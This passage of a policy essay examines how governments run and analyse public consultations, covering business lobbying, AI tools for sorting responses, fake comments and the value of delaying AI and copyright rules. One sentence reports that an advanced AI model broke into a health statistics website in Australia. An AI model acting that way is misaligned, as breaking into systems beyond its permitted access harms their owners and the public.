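Early studies found little sign that business had an unfair advantage. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee challenged that view in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). According to Fan and Yao's *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), the 2006 study found that only business commenters influenced the content of final rules.

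Love's later study found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text, so being cited does not necessarily mean having influence. When explaining their rules, agencies often cited comments that they had rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

Spangher and colleagues were more optimistic. They found that agencies directly adopted wording from 11% of comments that matched a provision the agency had revised, and from 26% of comments that matched a provision it had added. Human reviewers confirmed 80% of the direct adoptions in a sample they checked. These percentages leave out comments on provisions that stayed the same, so they are not success rates for all comments. Shared wording also doesn't prove where an idea came from, because an agency's own staff may have thought of the same correction.

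Fan and Yao studied 36 EPA rulemakings and 70,075 comments, and split the rules into single obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to report emissions. They could extract obligations from 29 of the drafts, 12,243 in all, and commenters had addressed fewer than 6% of them. The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 52% of the rest, which at first suggests that comments influence the rules.

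The link was no longer clear when Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule. Controversial rules may attract more comments and also change more, without the comments causing the changes. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference either. The EPA revised 62% of obligations that someone had opposed and 68% of those that someone had supported. Most revisions affected obligations that no comment had addressed, so Fan and Yao point to other possible causes, including White House review, lawsuits and second thoughts inside the agency.

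Fan and Yao's method may overstate how many obligations nobody mentioned, because the software checked only comments whose wording resembled the obligation. It would probably miss a letter that attacked the whole rule in general terms. The results also do not refute Yackee and Yackee, since Fan and Yao could only roughly separate organisations from individuals, and their organisations include campaign groups as well as companies.

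The main inequality arguably arises before an agency reads any comments, because some people are better able than others to find the clause that matters, understand it and propose a replacement. A parent might write that a draft rule fails to protect children, while a company's lawyer asks the agency to change "30 days" to "60 days" in a particular paragraph. Although both have the same right to comment, only the lawyer has given officials wording they can adopt.

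### Mass campaigns

Organised campaigns try to make up for this by sending many comments. Balla and colleagues (*Lost in the Flood?*, 2019) studied more than 1,000 campaigns in EPA rulemakings, in which an organisation's supporters sent identical or nearly identical comments. The agency sometimes acknowledged the campaigns, but the researchers found no sign that the comments changed the substance of rules.

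Companies also sponsor mass comment campaigns. *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* (Prasad) attributes 411 campaigns to environmental groups and 198 to agriculture, energy and other industries. The average campaign comment had 223 words.

The Center for Progressive Reform, an American advocacy organisation, argues that officials should not dismiss a comment just because a campaign suggested the wording, since companies pay professionals to draft theirs. This is a fair point about sincerity, because a person who copies a paragraph may believe it, but further copies give officials no new facts or arguments.

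Campaigns may have more effect on politicians. In *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, from a study of public pressure campaigns, Judge-Lord found that larger campaigns went together with more involvement by members of Congress, and that coalitions backed by more members were more likely to win. An issue that is already prominent could attract both the public and politicians, so the campaign may not be the only cause. Still, pressure through politicians could help explain why mass opposition seems to have had more effect in Britain, where elected ministers withdrew an unpopular copyright proposal under pressure from Parliament, than it usually has at the EPA.

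### Who gets a meeting

Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, note that researchers have documented extensive influence by organised groups both before and during the formal comment period. Groups also lobby later, when the White House's budget office reviews a rule. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules that went through this review and found that lobbying was associated with changes to the text. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

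This association may not be causal, because businesses may choose to lobby on the rules they have the best chance of changing. But it suggests that a study of comments alone could underestimate business influence, even if it measured the effect of every comment correctly.

Model developers had their own workshops with the experts who drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, said that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the code. According to Euronews (2025), they based this on interviews and lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes one confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and said it threatened AI innovation in Europe. The US mission to the EU also sent the Commission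 a letter opposing the code.

In June, the same campaign groups also prepared a case for the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They said that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Later that month, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the work neared its end.

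Meta objected to the code's content. The Commission defended the companies' involvement. When the final text appeared, its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that AI stakeholders had co-designed the code and that it was "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP. Her description matched the critics' complaint, but she was trying to persuade companies to sign a voluntary document. A drafter who needs companies' signatures has a reason to meet them, and that need also gives the companies bargaining power.

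The meetings also had a practical purpose, because developers know which tests they can run on their models. It is harder to tell what the meetings changed, since companies could also ask for weaker duties in their written comments, and even the final version did not satisfy Meta. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. That figure reflects how much they cared about those rules in general, but it does not measure what the spending achieved.

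In Australia, AI companies that wanted looser copyright rules could also offer investment. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, met the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, in April 2026 to discuss entering the Australian market and building data centres, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* (2026). By July, AI companies were proposing a fund for creators. Anthropic wanted to be able to train models legally in Australia before it listed on the stock exchange, according to So's *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (2026).

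The government's 2025 consultation paper did not offer a fund, but by October 2026 ministers were reportedly considering one, as the News/Media Alliance complained in its letter. Within months, an idea that companies had proposed outside the consultation had become a government option. This is the clearest sign of influence through access in any of the AI cases here. It is not proof, because others, including the policy organisation Good Ancestors, also supported a fund, and ministers had their own reasons to seek a compromise.

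Senior executives from OpenAI and Anthropic met ministers in September, days after the government's confidential proposals leaked. The MEAA, a union for journalists and performers, criticised the government for holding the meetings, according to VicNews' *Opt in to opt out?* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic openly objected to Australia's copyright law. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic push Australia for 'conditional' AI training approval* (2026) describes both companies as seeking conditional permission to use creative work for AI training, rather than an unrestricted right to use it.

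Rights holders also lobbied hard, but they had no investment to withhold. A minister who disappoints an AI company may lose a data centre straight away, whereas any votes lost by disappointing songwriters would not count until the next election.

Outsiders can study written comments because American agencies publish most of them. Meetings are much less well documented, and Australians learned what their government had been discussing only because someone leaked the papers. Research therefore covers the public part of the process, where AI companies appear less dominant, better than private conversations, where they may have the greatest advantage.

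## How are thousands of responses read and counted?

Ministers rarely read more than a summary of the responses to a consultation, so officials have to reduce thousands of replies to a few pages. They did this by hand for Britain's copyright consultation and with an AI tool for the one on children's online safety. The method affects how long the work takes and which arguments reach the summary, but it doesn't explain why only one of these consultations ended in a decision on its main question.

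### From replies to themes

The work usually has six steps:

1. Officials remove duplicates, where one person has sent the same reply twice.
2. They group template responses. Copies of a campaign letter from different people are not duplicates, but officials need to read the shared text only once and can then look for anything the senders added.
3. They find themes, the points that recur in answers to a question, such as "age checks threaten privacy".
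4. They assign each response to one or more themes.
5. They check the assignments.
6. They report the themes, often with the share of responses that mention each one.

A team working by hand usually drafts its list of themes from a sample. Official guidance cited in the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) recommends reading 100 to 200 responses. A random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of containing an argument that 1% of respondents make, but only an 18% chance of containing one that 0.1% make. Human readers can therefore miss rare arguments too, unless they keep adding themes as they read the rest.

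### Eighty officials or one AI tool

After the copyright consultation closed, the UK government promised that a person would read and analyse every response without using AI. Many respondents were writers and artists who objected to what AI companies had done with their work, and they would probably have been angry if a language model had processed their replies. According to the government, the Intellectual Property Office assembled about 80 officials, who recorded the themes in each answer and whether the respondent was for or against. They could also see which views tended to occur together. The government published the first preference figures on 15 December 2025, 293 days after the consultation closed.

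For the online safety consultation, officials used Consult, a tool built by the British government's Incubator for AI. Consult proposes themes, officials edit or discard them, and a language model then assigns each response to the remaining themes. DSIT used the themes from an early run of Consult, on roughly the first 12,000 responses, to guide the final analysis.

Because of the early run, officials risked missing new points in later replies, so Consult flagged late responses and those containing a lot of evidence. Officials then read the flagged responses that fitted no existing theme. They also read 279 individual emails themselves, because many came from organisations with detailed evidence and arrived near the deadline. Ministers announced the ban 20 days after the consultation closed.

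Consult saved time, but reading speed alone cannot explain the different outcomes. Eighty officials sharing 11,520 copyright responses would have had 144 each. At an hour per response, that is about four weeks of full-time work, although they presumably had other duties and read some responses more than once. Ministers had the preference figures by December but chose no option in March.

Ministers could quote some results two days after the online safety consultation closed because survey software adds up multiple-choice answers automatically. They could also act without a new Act of Parliament. Officials used Consult for the whole consultation, including the question about raising the age of consent for data use, but ministers deferred that decision without setting a date. Faster reading lets ministers who want to decide do so sooner, after properly considering the replies.

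### Measuring a tool's mistakes

Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses argue that a social media ban would isolate disabled children. A tool tags 220 responses with this theme, 170 of them correctly, so it has tagged 50 wrongly and missed 30.

- Precision is the share of the tool's tags that are right: 170 ÷ 220, or 77%.
- Recall is the share of the real cases that the tool found: 170 ÷ 200, or 85%.
- F1 combines the two into one score: 2 × 0.77 × 0.85 ÷ (0.77 + 0.85), or 0.81. A perfect tool would score 1.

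The tool's total is only 20 too high because the wrong tags more than offset the missed ones. A summary based on this total would report that 22% of respondents raised the point, when the true figure is 20%.

The British evaluations calculate F1 for each response and average the scores. They treat a human reviewer's tags as correct, although people often disagree about what a response means.

| Subject of the responses | How people reviewed the tags | F1, tool and reviewer | F1, two reviewers |
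|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | Corrected Consult's tags | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Water industry | Two groups of reviewers | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | Corrected Consult's tags | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Transport, separate tool, blind test | Worked without seeing the tool's tags | 0.75 | Not comparable |
| Transport, separate tool, live use | Corrected the tool's tags | 0.93 | Not comparable |

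The largest test of Consult involved 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses about disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) concluded that the tool agreed with reviewers more than reviewers agreed with each other, and found no meaningful difference in its accuracy between responses from disabled and non-disabled people.

The comparison with human reviewers is less impressive than it looks, because they saw Consult's tags before choosing their own. Suppose the tool assigns themes A and B to a response, one reviewer adds C, and another adds D. Each reviewer's list has an F1 score of 0.80 against the tool's list, but the two reviewers' lists score only 0.67 against each other. People who correct the same list will usually agree more with that list than with each other, even if both have found real omissions.

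The Department for Transport's separate tool scored much lower when people worked without seeing its tags. The blind and live tests used different questions, so seeing the tags may not explain the whole gap.

Another comparison is also biased in Consult's favour. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that, on the water review, the tool agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. The tool's figure was easier to achieve because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

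The savings in time and money are easier to accept. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the water review in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Overall, the evaluations suggest that Consult finds common themes about as well as people do, but they don't establish that it does better. In September 2026 the team was still testing the tool on a small number of live consultations and planned a wider roll-out in 2027, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

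### When a rare argument matters most

The Scottish test showed that Consult can handle common themes well and still miss new ones. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reported that reviewers left the tool's tags unchanged on 60% of responses. But reviewers used the label "Other", for points outside the agreed list, 793 times, while Consult used it only 47 times. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes or recorded general opposition. Others marked points missing from the list, and reviewers later said that most of these had appeared in a longer list before Consult condensed it.

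Makinson and colleagues considered the effect on the ranking of themes negligible. In their example question, though, the most common theme in Consult's results was different from the most common theme in the reviewers' results. The same two themes came top in both rankings, so the difference would matter little to an official looking for the main concerns, but it could change a minister's claim about what most concerned respondents.

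Rankings show even less about rare arguments. Suppose three of 1,000 responses come from schools for deaf children and point out that a draft ban would cover the video app their pupils use to sign to each other. If the tool misses all three, its average F1 score falls by at most 0.003. When the Incubator for AI compared rankings in the disability benefits test, it left out themes found in fewer than 5% of responses.

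When an argument is rare, missing a response that makes it does much more damage than wrongly tagging one that doesn't. Officials can discard an irrelevant response in seconds, but they cannot consider an objection left out of the summary. A tool that searches for rare arguments should therefore favour recall, even if officials have to read more irrelevant responses.

### Canada's AI-written summary

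Canada used language models more extensively for its 2025 consultation on a national AI strategy. Officials had 32 reports from an expert task force and about 64,600 answers to 26 questions. They used four models to sort the material into themes, and people reviewed the results at several stages. The government reported "at least a 90% success rate" in categorising responses. Officials then paraphrased or copied some of the models' output into the published summary.

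The summary appeared in February 2026, and officials said the method had saved months. But the strategy, which the minister had first planned for the end of 2025, did not appear until June.

In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Attard-Frost objected that officials had not disclosed their prompts, their thresholds or how they had checked the results. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell what the 90% measures. Respondents also could not keep their answers out of the models.

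In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) compared the task force's reports with the official summary of them. Some experts wanted rules quickly, while others warned that broad regulation would slow adoption and hurt Canadian companies. The official summary left out most of that disagreement and presented trust as a goal everyone shared. Geist himself summarised the reports with ChatGPT and Perplexity, so his method had some of the same weaknesses, but he published his ChatGPT summary and readers could check it against the reports.

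Officials also did not report how many people had raised each theme. The news site BetaKit searched the public responses for keywords and found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and about harms in 34.6% (BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*). This measure is crude because someone who calls privacy fears exaggerated still uses the word "privacy".

Global News reported that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, had said the analysis followed government rules and that he would publish the comments. His office referred BetaKit to the published summary and data but did not explain how officials had weighted the responses. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the legal scholar Teresa Scassa partly defended the analysis, noting that people also slant what they summarise and that critics could find the problems because the government had disclosed its use of AI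 and released the data. She also warned that describing a technical process can make a summary seem more objective than it is.

### Fake and machine-written comments

The usefulness of a count also depends on who sent the replies. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, which made the totals useless as a measure of public opinion. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, many in the names of real people who had not agreed to them. A college student who supported the rules had used software to send another 7.7 million under invented names.

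Language models make mass comment campaigns harder to detect because they can word every comment differently. In June 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area voted down rules meant to reduce sales of gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments through an AI-assisted campaign platform. According to the Los Angeles Times, staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written to the regulator. Staff contacted too few people to establish how many comments were fake or whether fake comments affected the vote.

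A comment written with AI can be genuine. A shop owner who struggles with English may ask a chatbot to draft a reply, then check it and send it under her own name. Officials have more reason to worry about stolen identities, invented experiences and one person posing as thousands.

In its shorter surveys for parents and young people, part of the 2026 online safety consultation, DSIT blocked repeat entries and included questions to catch automated replies. In the full questionnaire, it looked for repeated text, suspiciously fast answers and many responses from the same internet address. These checks can catch crude attempts to submit many replies, but someone who rewords each reply and uses many addresses could evade them. They can also flag honest people, since everyone in a school may share an address.

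Officials could also ask respondents to confirm an email address, contact a sample of them, or count verified and unverified replies separately. Stricter identity checks would stop more fake replies but might discourage some people from responding, such as those who fear their employer.

### Counting themes or finding arguments

Fake replies do the most damage when officials treat the number of responses as evidence. If someone anonymously points out that two clauses of a draft contradict each other, officials can check the clauses without knowing who that person is. The writer's identity matters more when a comment relies on personal experience, such as a parent's account of how a child got around an age check.

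Counting themes suits a poll of a representative sample. In a consultation, people also choose which points to mention, so even an accurate count of themes may not measure support for them. DSIT gives the example of people who answered a question about age limits with only a number, which expressed a clear view but gave no reasons for Consult to tag.

DSIT also says that consultations should bring out a range of insights, but its summaries describe each theme mainly by how many responses mention it. "Very few" means up to 5%, so if everyone who took the full questionnaire answered a question, the phrase could describe one person or more than 1,200. One of those people might have found a flaw that would make the rule unworkable.

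Finding arguments requires a different kind of summary that records each distinct point, the evidence for it and the official answer. The Department for Transport's tool goes some way towards this by listing rare "golden insights" alongside the main themes. In blind tests, the tool found about 75% of the themes that people had identified, but that figure does not show how many rare insights it missed.

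DSIT's officials looked for individual arguments in the emails they read by hand, and sometimes highlighted a point that only one sender had made. This was easier to do for 279 emails than for 24,534 questionnaires. A charity that sent its own letter therefore had a better chance of a careful human reading than a parent who made the same point in a survey box.

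## When is waiting justified, and who gains from it?

A government that has read every response carefully may still have good reason to wait. A court may be about to settle part of the question, a study may be due, or a mistaken rule may be hard to undo. But ministers can give the same reasons when they don't want to choose. Whether a delay makes sense depends on what ministers could learn by waiting, what harm the delay could do, and whether anyone is required to return to the question.

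### What a year's delay is worth

Suppose a ministry is considering a rule that will either gain the country 100 or lose it 60, with equal probability. Adopting the rule now is worth 20 on average, and rejecting it is worth nothing. If the ministry waits a year, the possible gain falls to 80 because the country misses a year of benefits.

If the ministry learns during the year which case holds, it will adopt the rule only if the rule is good, so waiting is worth 40. If it learns nothing and adopts the rule anyway, waiting is worth 10.

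Under the default, companies might also put off investments and licences until they know what the law will be. If that uncertainty costs 30 over the year, waiting is worth only 10 even with full learning, and the ministry should act now.

| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | ½ × 100 − ½ × 60 | 20 |
| Wait and learn which case holds | ½ × 80 | 40 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then adopt | ½ × 80 − ½ × 60 | 10 |
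| Wait and learn, while the default costs 30 | ½ × 80 − 30 | 10 |

A ministry that waits a year for evidence usually can't be sure it will get an answer. If the chance that it does is p, waiting is worth 10 + 30p before subtracting any loss from the default. Without such a loss, waiting is better than acting now if p is above one third. If the loss is 10, p has to be above two thirds.

The ability to repeal a rule weakens the case for waiting. Suppose a year of experience with the rule would show whether it works, and repealing a bad rule then would limit the loss to 20. Acting now would be worth 40, the same as waiting if waiting fully resolved the uncertainty.

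Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, analysed a similar choice about pollution, in which irreversible policy costs are a reason to wait and irreversible damage is a reason to act. In his example, a policy costs $2 billion, which society can't recover, and has expected benefits of $2.5 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit test favours adopting it immediately. But if the government will know in ten years whether the pollution is more or less harmful than expected, waiting is better by $87 million. When Pindyck halved the rate at which the pollution disappears, so that the damage lasts longer, acting immediately became better by $162 million.

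### Does time bring evidence?

Economists who model AI make different assumptions about how people learn about its risks. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns over time, and conclude that it should adopt AI gradually. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing. If people discover harms only by using AI, slower adoption delays the discovery. Faster adoption may then be better, especially if people can stop using AI once they find a problem.

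Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They favour capping how fast a technology can expand and having the regulator revise the cap as information arrives. In their model, this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know exactly what companies know or want. They leave the level of the cap to democratic debate.

These models are about slowing a technology, whereas a ministry that defers a rule usually lets the technology continue. But the distinction between the two kinds of learning still helps. British ministers will learn how foreign courts rule on AI training whatever they do. They can't observe how many right holders would use a British opt-out until they offer one, although European experience may give them some idea. Waiting is therefore a better way to learn about court rulings than about use of an opt-out.

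Companies also hold some of the evidence and may not want to share it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of what developers know about their products remains proprietary. A ministry that waits for companies to volunteer this information may know less a year later. According to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025), the average score in an index of AI companies' transparency fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Only four of the 13 companies had comprehensively evaluated risks before releasing their models.

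### The debate over evidence-based AI policy

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. They also wanted a blueprint matching possible future conditions with policy responses. Transformer, a publication about AI, compared the blueprint to "if-then commitments", which require a developer to add certain protections if its model gains a certain ability.

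Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that requiring too much evidence before regulating can stop governments from getting the evidence they need. They separated substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Process rules might require companies to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They accepted that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but considered it a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce information. They listed 15 such measures and found that Britain had only one in February 2025, a government institute that studies AI.

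They also warned that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay rules on tobacco, acid rain and climate change. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". That overstates it, since a company that wants delay may still be right that the evidence is poor. This history is a good reason to ask people who want more evidence what evidence would change their minds.

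The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also called for incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complained that Bommasani's group gave regulators no particular role in this. They mainly disagree about how much a government should require of companies while it is still learning.

On this reasoning, Britain's deferral on disclosure is harder to defend than its deferral on a copyright exception. A disclosure rule would have produced some of the evidence about AI training that ministers said they lacked. Casper and colleagues consider the burden of most process rules light. Developers objected to very detailed disclosure, but they had offered general summaries themselves.

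The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the wider problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lead to ineffective or harmful policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to risks. Sometimes the evidence is harm that has already happened. Australia, for example, announced duties for developers of the most advanced models only after one such model had broken into a health statistics website.

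### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, the technology has become part of how they live and work, and changing it is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge didn't think the problem was insurmountable and that he favoured forms of control that could adapt to new evidence.

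Business practice on copyright has changed while ministers wait. The UK government cites an estimate that 79% of the top news sites have some protection against AI companies collecting their content. Reddit, which used to let automated programs copy its pages, began to require authorisation and then sold licences to OpenAI and Google. Companies that have invested in these arrangements may resist a law that makes the arrangements redundant. Developers also can't easily remove one author's work from a model they've already trained.

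Rules can become entrenched too. Britain's copyright protection for computer-generated works had been law for almost four decades before ministers proposed to abolish it. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by writing a review into the rule. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends periodic review and updating as the normal approach to new technologies. A review works only if lawmakers are willing to change a rule that companies and the public have got used to.

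### Who gains from the default?

One can find out who gains from a default by comparing each group's position under existing law with its position under each proposed reform. The answer also depends on who can work around existing law during the delay and who has to stop and wait.

In Britain, who gains from waiting seems to depend on a company's size as well as its industry. The UK government acknowledges that British copyright law may affect a small British company adapting existing models more than a large American developer that trains abroad. Among right holders, a big publisher can block crawlers, pay lawyers and sell access to its archive. Researchers counted 14 licensing deals for 2024, involving only four AI companies, all American. It is often unclear whether such deals pay freelance creators anything, and suing can cost a small right holder more than they are likely to recover.

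The large companies on both sides may therefore find the default tolerable, and they have the most resources to spend on consultations. Each may still want reform but prefer the default to the reform its opponents want.

Suppose a publisher and an AI company expect a court or a future government to eventually choose between them. Each values winning at 8 and losing at 1, and a compromise today would give each 5. If both think they have an even chance of winning, waiting is worth 4.5 to each, so they accept the compromise. If both think they have a 70% chance, waiting is worth 5.9 to each, so they refuse it. They can't both have a 70% chance, but each refusal is reasonable given what that side believes.

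If both sides expect to gain by waiting, each only has to block the other's proposal, and officials see a lack of consensus. Something like this may have happened in Britain, where many right holders told the government that copyright law had little or no ambiguity, while developers disputed how existing exceptions apply. An official who wants a compromise could start by asking each side what it expects to gain by waiting.

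### Why a vague answer can suit a government

The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than winning credit, because voters notice losses more than gains. They can avoid blame by keeping a divisive choice off the agenda. Promising to explore options works better than refusing, because one group would know from a refusal that it had lost.

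Vague wording can also make it easier to change course. In *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984), the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg described how people with different aims can each read what they want into an ambiguous statement, and how the speaker can later deny having meant any particular reading. The Australian prime minister's promise to give artists "control" over their work could be read in more than one way, although the published record doesn't show whether he chose the word for that reason.

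Eisenberg also saw a benefit in ambiguity, since it can let people work together without first agreeing on everything. Diplomats call this "constructive ambiguity". Northern Ireland's 1998 peace agreement was vague about what would happen if paramilitary groups didn't disarm, which helped rival parties accept it. But the vagueness only postponed the dispute over disarmament, and it contributed to a crisis in 2000, when the British government suspended the new administration because the IRA had not begun to disarm. The IRA finished disarming in 2005.

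A government that defends vague wording as a way to keep negotiations going should be able to say who is negotiating, about what and until when. This defence is weak if no meetings are planned.

The motive for waiting is hard to identify from outside. McConnell and 't Hart trace some inaction to how individuals cope with their work and to problems with information inside organisations, so a vague answer may come from an overworked department rather than a minister who is deliberately stalling. The usual explanation for Britain's lack of an AI bill, relations with the Trump administration, is also open to doubt. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* calls it convenient and looks for causes in domestic politics as well.

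### Four signs of a justified delay

Because motives are so hard to establish, it is more useful to check what a government has published. The three features of a dated deferral, together with a stated test for acting, suggest that it is waiting for a reason:

1. It names the evidence it lacks.
2. It says who will obtain that evidence.
3. It sets a date for returning to the question.
4. It states what finding would lead it to act, or to drop the idea.

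*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies should adopt AI, cites earlier research to explain why the last two matter. Being able to wait is valuable only if there is a meaningful decision to make later. People should also set the test before they see the results, or they can reinterpret any finding as a reason to wait longer. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly advises people assessing AI systems to set the standard of evidence before testing where they can.

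The table applies the four signs to Britain's deferral of a decision on a copyright exception for AI training and the EU's delay of duties for stand-alone high-risk AI.

| Sign | Britain's copyright exception | EU duties for high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|
| Named evidence | Research on licensing and on how copyright affects AI companies | Missing technical standards and guidelines |
| Owner | The government, for its own research | The standards bodies and the European Commission |
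| Date | None for returning to the question | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| Test for acting | Ministers must be "confident" that reform will meet their objectives | None needed, because the duties start on that date |

Britain's test is so vague that no result could fail it. Ministers could have promised, for example, to draft an exception if their study of the AI sector found that more than a third of British developers had moved training abroad because of copyright, and to abandon the idea if fewer than one in ten had. I invented those thresholds, and people would argue about them, but the study could measure whether they were met.

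The EU's delay meets the conditions better, although it can still do harm. European lawmakers would have to pass another law to postpone the date again, whereas British ministers can extend their delay by doing nothing.

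## Which consultation designs produce results that can be acted on and accepted?

Officials settle most features of a consultation before anyone replies, including what they ask, whom they ask and what happens if nobody agrees. A good design must produce a result that officials can act on and that the people who lose have some reason to accept. Some designs meet only one of these conditions. Australia's one-day consultation on its social media ban made it easy for officials to act but gave opponents little reason to feel heard.

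### How far can procedure win over losers?

The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), many of whom had dealt with the police or courts. He concluded that their view of an authority depended more on whether it had treated them fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted. Much of the case for public consultation rests on this idea.

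In a series of experiments reported in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found that people's willingness to accept a decision depended mostly on whether they liked the outcome. The procedures that governments can control made little difference. People who dislike the outcome can also come to see the procedure as unfair, so surveys may exaggerate how much fairness matters.

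The experiments did not involve organised industries with their income at stake, which would probably be even harder to win over. No consultation will make a songwriter content with AI companies training on her songs without paying her. It can more realistically aim to get her best argument to the person who decides and let her see why it failed. She may then fight the decision in court or at an election without also claiming that the process was rigged.

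### Draft text or broad principles

In January 2026 Lisa Nandy, then Britain's culture secretary, told the Lords' Communications and Digital Committee that opt-outs raised problems the government "had not anticipated or fully understood" before it consulted. Oliver Ilott, a senior official, gave the example of a blog that quotes a paragraph from a novel. If the novelist has opted out, a developer can't tell from the blog's code.

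If officials had tried to write the rule first, they would have had to specify whether an opt-out covers every copy of the paragraph or only the one on the novelist's own website. They would probably have found the problem before asking 11,520 people about it. A draft also helps people who don't get the outcome they wanted, because they can compare it with the final text, as people could in California.

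However, consulting on legal text favours people with lawyers, and people may assume from a finished draft that the decision has already been made. Governments can consult twice, first on options in plain language and then on a draft. That takes longer, and the second round may change nothing, as happened in California.

### Preferred option or several open ones

Nandy told the same committee that "it was a mistake to start with a preferred model" on copyright. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, agreed that it was probably the wrong approach.

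That lesson may be too broad. Ministers also stated a preference on computer-generated works, and they reached a decision there. On AI training, they dropped their preference and still made no choice, although Kendall had told the committee two months earlier that "to govern is to choose". The problem with the opt-out was that ministers preferred it before they knew whether it would work.

Consulting on a preferred option gives officials something to adopt if nobody finds a serious flaw, but opponents will suspect the decision has already been made. Presenting several options without a preference looks fairer but leaves officials with more work afterwards. Officials can compromise by publishing their criteria for choosing and a provisional score for each option. Respondents can then dispute particular scores, and officials can show which ones they changed.

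It also helps to ask which options people would tolerate. Britain's copyright survey recorded only which options respondents preferred, so ministers did not learn what either side would tolerate.

### Splitting a disputed package

Separating questions lets officials finish the easier ones. The law firm Simmons & Simmons called Britain's copyright report *A masterclass in can-kicking* but still noted some movement on computer-generated works and digital replicas.

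Kendall resisted splitting the rest. When peers asked about disclosure and licensing, she replied that "this thing is a package together and has to work together". The argument has some force, because separate votes can prevent useful trades. Suppose two proposals would affect the two sides as follows:

| Proposal | Creators | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must disclose training data | +6 | −2 |
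| Researchers may copy works without a licence | −1 | +5 |
| Both together | +5 | +3 |

If each side can block whatever harms it, neither proposal passes alone. Together they leave both sides better off.

But a package can hold back a measure that was nearly ready. At the January hearing, Nandy said the government had already committed to legislating on transparency and that "we have not yet heard a reason not to do that". Yet in March ministers proposed only to develop best practice. Governments could ask every question separately, then group decisions only where a gain on one question would offset a loss on another.

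Another way to split the problem is by industry. Contributors to a June 2026 meeting of MPs, academics and creative businesses wanted policy assessed sector by sector, because AI affects music, photography, publishing and journalism differently (Policy Connect's *Parliamentary roundtable on AI, copyright and the creative industries*). Separate rules might fit each industry better, but a developer who copied a web page containing an article, a photograph and a song might have to follow three sets of rules.

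### A representative panel beside an open call

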